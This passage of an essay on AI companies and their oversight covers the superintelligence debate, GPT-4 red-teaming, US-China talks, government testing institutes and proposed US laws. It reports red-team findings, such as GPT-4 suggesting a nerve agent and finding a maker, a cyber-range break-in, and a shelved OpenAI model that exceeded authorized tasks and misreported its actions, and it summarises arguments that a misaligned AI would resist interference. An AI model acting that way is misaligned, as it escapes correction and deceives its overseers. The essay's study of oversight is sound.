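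One objection is that a public plan to win military superiority gives China a strong reason to race harder. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk also asked Amodei about the tension between restricting exports and believing that AI will improve life for everyone. The essay's answer is an offer to share the benefits. That might work with small and medium-sized countries, but China would have to accept permanent military inferiority in return.

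The plan also depends on democratic governments using AI responsibly. Amodei says they should use it in every way that doesn't undermine their own values, and he rules out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over those two limits. Even if democracies win, someone still has to decide what an elected government may do with AI, and it is odd for a private company to do so.

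#### Should careful companies lead?

Anthropic's founders believed that others would build powerful AI even if they didn't, and that it was better to have a company focused on safety among the leaders. Such a company can study the most capable models and influence policy. It can also set standards that competitors feel pressure to copy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top".

Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed Elon Musk so much that he helped start OpenAI as a rival, according to Fortune (2026). Dario Amodei then left OpenAI because he distrusted its leaders, as he told Bloomberg's Emily Chang in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Each time, people who thought the existing company couldn't be trusted with AI started another one, adding a competitor to the race.

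Some evidence supports Amodei's side. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within nine months. But nobody can directly test whether Anthropic's influence on safety outweighed the extra competition it created. Anthropic also needs investors as much as its rivals do. In January 2026 it was in talks to raise $25bn or more at a valuation of $350bn, according to an FT report in The Irish Times (2026).

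Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* that Amodei thinks a small group of AI leaders, himself included, should not be in charge of the technology's future, and that governments should regulate it more. He doesn't claim that good intentions are enough, which makes his position more consistent. If careful companies should lead only until there is proper outside control, the argument for Anthropic depends on that control arriving in time.

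### How the predictions turned out

The leaders were mostly right about what AI would be able to do. Altman told Murgia in 2023 that OpenAI's agents would take on increasingly complex tasks, such as executing code and making payments, and companies now sell agents that do this. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). That was too early for most employers, but by January 2026 AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's own products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

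Altman had also told Murgia that the "biggest missing piece" was the ability to create new knowledge. He said Isaac Newton could not have invented calculus just by reading textbooks, and neither could OpenAI's models. Three years later, AI systems are proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, so that limitation has largely gone, at least in mathematics.

His financial forecast was also right, if anything too modest. OpenAI had 375 employees when Murgia interviewed Murati and has about 4,500 now, with revenue of roughly $50bn in 2026. The prediction in Murgia's article that the industry's dependence on Nvidia was "unlikely to last much longer" was less accurate. OpenAI ordered chips from AMD and Broadcom in 2025, but it also agreed to buy a very large number from Nvidia.

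Medicine has moved more slowly. In January 2025 Hassabis hoped that drugs designed with Isomorphic's AI would be in clinical trials by the end of the year, but he later moved the date to the end of 2026. The delay fits Amodei's point about bottlenecks. It is too early to judge Amodei's medical forecast, because its five-to-ten-year period begins only when powerful AI arrives. Anthropic said in 2025 that such AI could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

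The leaders' warnings have also become more urgent. In the January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Altman told the FT in 2025 that holding back might be necessary at times, and in September 2026 he, Amodei and Musk all backed a slowdown. Senator Chris Murphy responded that the industry "can't" protect Americans, according to International Business Times UK's *Chris Murphy Says AI Industry 'Can't' Protect Americans* (2026). The same week, Nolan (2026) reported in *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing* that the companies' leaders disagreed about who should regulate them.

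## Who should check the AI companies

Helen Toner told the Financial Times in October 2023, while she was a director of OpenAI, that she thought most executives of AI companies were "taking the risks seriously" and wanted to do the right thing. But they were also building the systems and stood to profit from them, so she wanted regulators and the public, as well as the companies' own boards, to oversee them. The newspaper published her remarks on 18 November, the day after she and three other directors dismissed Altman.

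She gave the interview before the crisis, so she can't have adopted this view to excuse the board's defeat. Losing made her blunter, and in May 2024 she and Tasha McCauley wrote in The Economist that, in their experience, "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

### The superintelligence debate on Tech Tonic

Three days before Altman's dismissal, Murgia and John Thornhill, the FT's innovation editor, began a five-part podcast series. In *Superintelligent AI*, Murgia and Thornhill (2023) first asked how close companies were to human-level AI and whether superintelligence threatened humanity's existence. A week later, they asked why companies were building something they feared and how governments should regulate it.

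Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. He argues that nobody knows how to reliably give an AI the right goals. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would have the motive and the ability to stop people from interfering with it, so developers might not get a second attempt. In March 2023 he called in Time magazine for a worldwide halt to training the largest models, although he thought governments were unlikely to agree. If he is right, supervising the companies better won't be enough, because even a careful company doesn't know how to build superintelligence safely.

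Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, is less certain that disaster will follow, but he thinks even a modest chance of human extinction justifies strict regulation. He began warning about extinction in 2023, and the podcast Obsolete compared him to the Manhattan Project physicists who later opposed the hydrogen bomb.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against Bengio in a public debate on existential risk in June 2023. Rudyard Griffiths interviewed both men for the Canadian news site The Hub before the debate. LeCun told the FT that October that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that debating existential risk was premature until someone could design a system that learned as well as a cat.

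The argument from cats is less convincing now. AI systems still learn very differently from animals, but their recent progress in mathematics makes it hard to maintain that they are too weak to worry about. LeCun's point about domination is better, but it assumes that developers can choose what their systems will try to do, and recent tests at OpenAI give some reason to doubt that.

#### Can good intentions survive competition?

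Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that the world could not leave the development of AI solely to private companies, even though he has an obvious interest in the industry's success.

Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, suggests that good intentions might make little difference because competition between companies resembles natural selection. Companies that spend less time on checks and hand more decisions to AI grow faster, and cautious rivals have to copy them or fall behind. A well-meaning chief executive then faces much the same pressure as a reckless one. His argument is most convincing where safety takes time and customers can't see the result, but a careful company may do well where customers will pay for reliability.

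LeCun was suspicious of the companies because he thought some of those warning about catastrophe wanted rules that would shut out smaller competitors and openly available models. Meta was giving away its own models at the time, so it had a commercial interest in the argument too. A licensing system could protect the public and still help the largest companies, since they can most easily afford to comply.

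#### Future risks and present harms

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, object to how the debate is framed. In a 2021 paper, they and two colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that put together likely sequences of words without understanding them. When thousands of people signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, the four replied that regulators should deal with what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking data without consent and concentrating power.

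Gebru also distrusts the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI. In the fourth episode, Murgia and Thornhill looked at the Extropians, a group of futurists from the early 1990s who hoped technology would transform the human condition. Murgia said that people like the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, who calls himself an extropian, see powerful AI as "the key to the evolution of the human species", according to a transcript excerpt from the Center for Genetics and Society. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group extropianism with effective altruism and five other movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They discuss it in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, part of a series on eugenics.

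The history of an idea can explain why rich people find it attractive, but it can't show whether AI is dangerous. Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, said in the series that he was also worried about the Extropians' influence, but he also takes the risk of extinction very seriously.

Bengio regards the choice between AI ethics and AI safety as a false one, and some experimental evidence supports him. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain. Headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about bias or misinformation. But the experiments measured public opinion, and one kind of risk could still crowd out the other on the agenda of legislators, who have limited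 time.

### OpenAI's red team for GPT-4

Testers can look for both kinds of harm at once, as OpenAI's testers did before the release of GPT-4. Murgia (2023) reported in *OpenAI's red team* that the company had hired about 50 academics and other experts to test the model for six months. The FT spoke to more than a dozen of them.

Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. He used plug-ins, which give a model access to outside information and services, to connect it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place to make the compound. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, found that GPT-4 invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Boru Gollo, a Nairobi lawyer and the only African tester, got prejudiced answers from the model about particular groups.

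OpenAI used the findings to retrain the model. Lauren Kahn, who studied military uses of AI, was surprised by how much detail the model gave when helping with a cyberattack, but she and other security testers saw its answers become considerably safer. Many of the testers thought OpenAI had done a rigorous job. The testing had value beyond good publicity, because the red team found dangerous behaviour and OpenAI fixed at least some of it before the public could use the model.

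The testing was also small in scale. Each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. The whole team therefore spent at most 2,000 hours, for around $200,000. If a million people used GPT-4 for one minute each, their combined time would be more than eight times that. Sifted quotes another tester, Paul Röttger, who expected unknown risks to emerge as more people used the models, because "you can ask these models to do anything".

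Heather Frase, who had experience testing major defence systems, told Murgia that OpenAI should keep testing after the launch because systems behave differently in real use. She wanted a public ledger of incidents, like those for consumer fraud. California partly met this aim in 2025 with a law requiring large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Hendrycks, who was also on the red team, worried about plug-ins that could act on a user's behalf, and asked what would happen if a chatbot could access someone's bank account.

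A red team also has no power to stop a release. Nathan Labenz, a tester and start-up founder, later said on his own podcast that he had taken his concerns to an OpenAI director, who had not yet tried GPT-4. By his account, the company then dropped him from the programme. Another red-team member, Aviv Ovadya, told McCarty Carino in the month of GPT-4's release that this kind of testing had to go further (*GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*).

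OpenAI later made outside testing more regular by inviting experts to join a standing network of testers (OpenAI, 2023), but it still set the terms. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* lists the decisions involved in a testing campaign, including what the testers examine, who they are, which versions of the model they see and what form their reports take. The cut in testing time that Cristina Criddle reported also matters, because even excellent testers can't find much in a few days.

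### Unofficial talks in Geneva

Safety standards in one country may not help much if companies elsewhere ignore them. In January 2024 the FT revealed that staff from American AI companies had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization that works mainly in the Middle East and North Africa, arranged the meetings.

Summaries of the report differ on who took part in the talks. Cohen (2024), in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, names only OpenAI and Anthropic. DailyAI and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* add Cohere, which they describe as American. Cohere is Canadian, and Cohen mentions Canadian organizations at the talks, so he probably just left out its name. The Chinese participants were experts from Tsinghua University and other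 state-backed institutions.

The participants discussed the risks of AI, investment in safety research and possible technical cooperation. One of them told the FT that if this group agreed, it would be "much easier to bring the others along". The White House and British and Chinese officials knew of the plans, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Unofficial meetings let people try out ideas without committing their governments to anything.

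For the same reason, nobody there could commit a company or a country to anything. DailyAI reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, which were building China's leading models, did not attend, and that Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part. The participants said the talks had influenced the UN Security Council's discussion of AI and Britain's AI summit that year, but outsiders can't tell how much without a published agreement.

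U.S. and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks on AI. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive", but Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the meeting failed to deliver meaningful progress. Unofficial contacts grew in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count of 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, but warns that the two sides' expectations differ widely.

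Governments have taken up the subject again. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported plans for regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The Geneva meetings may have helped make the subject respectable, but they have not yet led to any rule that a company must follow.

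### The US-UK agreement on testing

In April 2024 Britain and the US agreed to work together on testing AI models, the first such agreement between two countries. The FT's report, which Ars Technica republished as *US, UK ink AI pact modeled on intel-sharing agreements* (2024), says the two governments based the agreement on the partnership between their signals intelligence agencies. Their AI safety institutes would exchange researchers and jointly develop ways to independently evaluate companies' models. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* adds that they would share access to models.

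This addressed one of the red team's main weaknesses, because the testers would work for governments. The British institute had already hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and started testing unreleased models. It also drew on the intelligence agency GCHQ's expertise in cyber security, which few academics could match.

But companies gave access voluntarily. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta had signed commitments to let the institute examine their latest models, and Britain's science minister, Michelle Donelan, said the government did not plan to regulate AI more broadly in the near term because it was changing too fast. An institute that relies on voluntary access can tell a company that a model is dangerous but can't force it to act. The American institute had not yet begun its work.

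Since then, Britain's institute has replaced "safety" in its name with "security", and the American one has become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Official language has also changed. In 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the two countries were "running at" concerns about AI. The White House's later *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom, which covers technology in general, begins with hopes for "the next Golden Age of Innovation".

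The British institute has nevertheless become a serious tester. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. No earlier OpenAI model had managed it, even with those advantages. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the models' cyber abilities.

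In this case, an outside body with the right expertise checked a company's judgement and published its findings, which is an improvement on 2023. But it published them after GPT-6.2 Astra had gone on sale, and it had no legal power to delay the launch.

### OpenAI's own safeguards since 2024

The charity that controls OpenAI kept that control partly because of outside pressure. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would have ended it. The company dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states. When the business became a public benefit corporation that October, the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

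The attorneys general also secured conditions on safety. A committee of the Foundation can stop a release, and on safety and security questions the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. These protections are stronger than those OpenAI first proposed, which is a reason not to leave such decisions to the company. But they may be weaker than they look, because nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the change took effect and so were largely supervising themselves.

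The best recent evidence for self-regulation came in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex the next month. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, it had done worse than the previous model in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within the tasks users had authorized, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

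Those are serious faults in a system that works with little supervision, and customers would struggle to notice them. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relies on a New York Times report. OpenAI gave up a planned product during a fierce race, which a company that cared only about speed would not have done. But that doesn't guarantee it will decide well next time, and OpenAI still chose the tests, decided what counted as a pass, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November on its own authority.

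Shortly afterwards, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). The shelved model supports this reply. Robinson's criticism is one person's judgement, but his job gave him an unusually good view of how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public. Robinson and OpenAI could both be right, since a company can stop one bad release and still put too much pressure on the people who check its models.

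### What governments can do now

The US government has shown that it can stop an AI company quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic took two models offline worldwide to comply with a government order, after reports of a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). Five days later Amodei called for the US to lead international AI governance, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. The government's order came after customers had started using the models. Requiring tests before release would protect the public earlier and let companies know in advance what they have to show.

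Such a system does not yet exist in the US. A June 2026 executive order began to set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* calls the process "voluntary, contested, and incomplete". At least nine government bodies have some role, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating models or deciding on their release. The EU has gone further. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

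The leaders of AI companies also discussed global testing standards with heads of government at the G7 summit that June. Semafor's *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7* reports that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis. That board coordinates financial regulators but can't force them to do anything, so a similar body for AI would still need national regulators with powers of their own.

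Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals to create one in the US. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they would go, according to Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
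- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable if their models harmed third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

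None of the three proposals is law, but Schiff's bill would make the biggest difference in a case like GPT-6.1 Astra. The public now depends on OpenAI to hold back a model that fails its tests. Under the bill, the company would have to persuade a regulator before releasing the model. The regulator would need people who can judge the evidence, many of whom work for the companies it would oversee.

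Companies are also trying to shape the rules. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the draft would also have overridden some state laws, but that Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.
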